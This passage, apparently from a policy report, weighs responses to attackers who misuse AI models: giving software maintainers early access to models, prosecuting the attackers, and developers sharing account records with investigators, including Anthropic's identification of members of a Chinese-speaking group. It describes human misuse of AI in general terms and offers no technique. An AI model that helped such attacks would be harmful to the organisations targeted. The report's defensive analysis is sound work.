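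Early access is less useful to organisations that are slow to install updates. It also gives the model to more people before release, which makes theft or misuse more likely. Developers can reduce that risk by starting with the maintainers of widely used software, since one repair to that software can protect many organisations.

Prosecution targets the attacker, so it can work whichever model they use. An arrest can end a campaign that would otherwise continue from new accounts, and fear of arrest may discourage other attackers. But prosecution is slow, and a government is unlikely to hand over people who spied for it. Prosecution is more promising against criminals and lone activists in countries that cooperate with the victims' police.

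Developers can help investigators because their records may contain an attacker's instructions, mistakes and clues to who they are. Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates, and it shares information from its cases with the authorities where appropriate. An attacker who moves to a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no such records with a developer. Blocking that person may still be right, but investigators then have to rely on what they find on the victims' and the attacker's computers.
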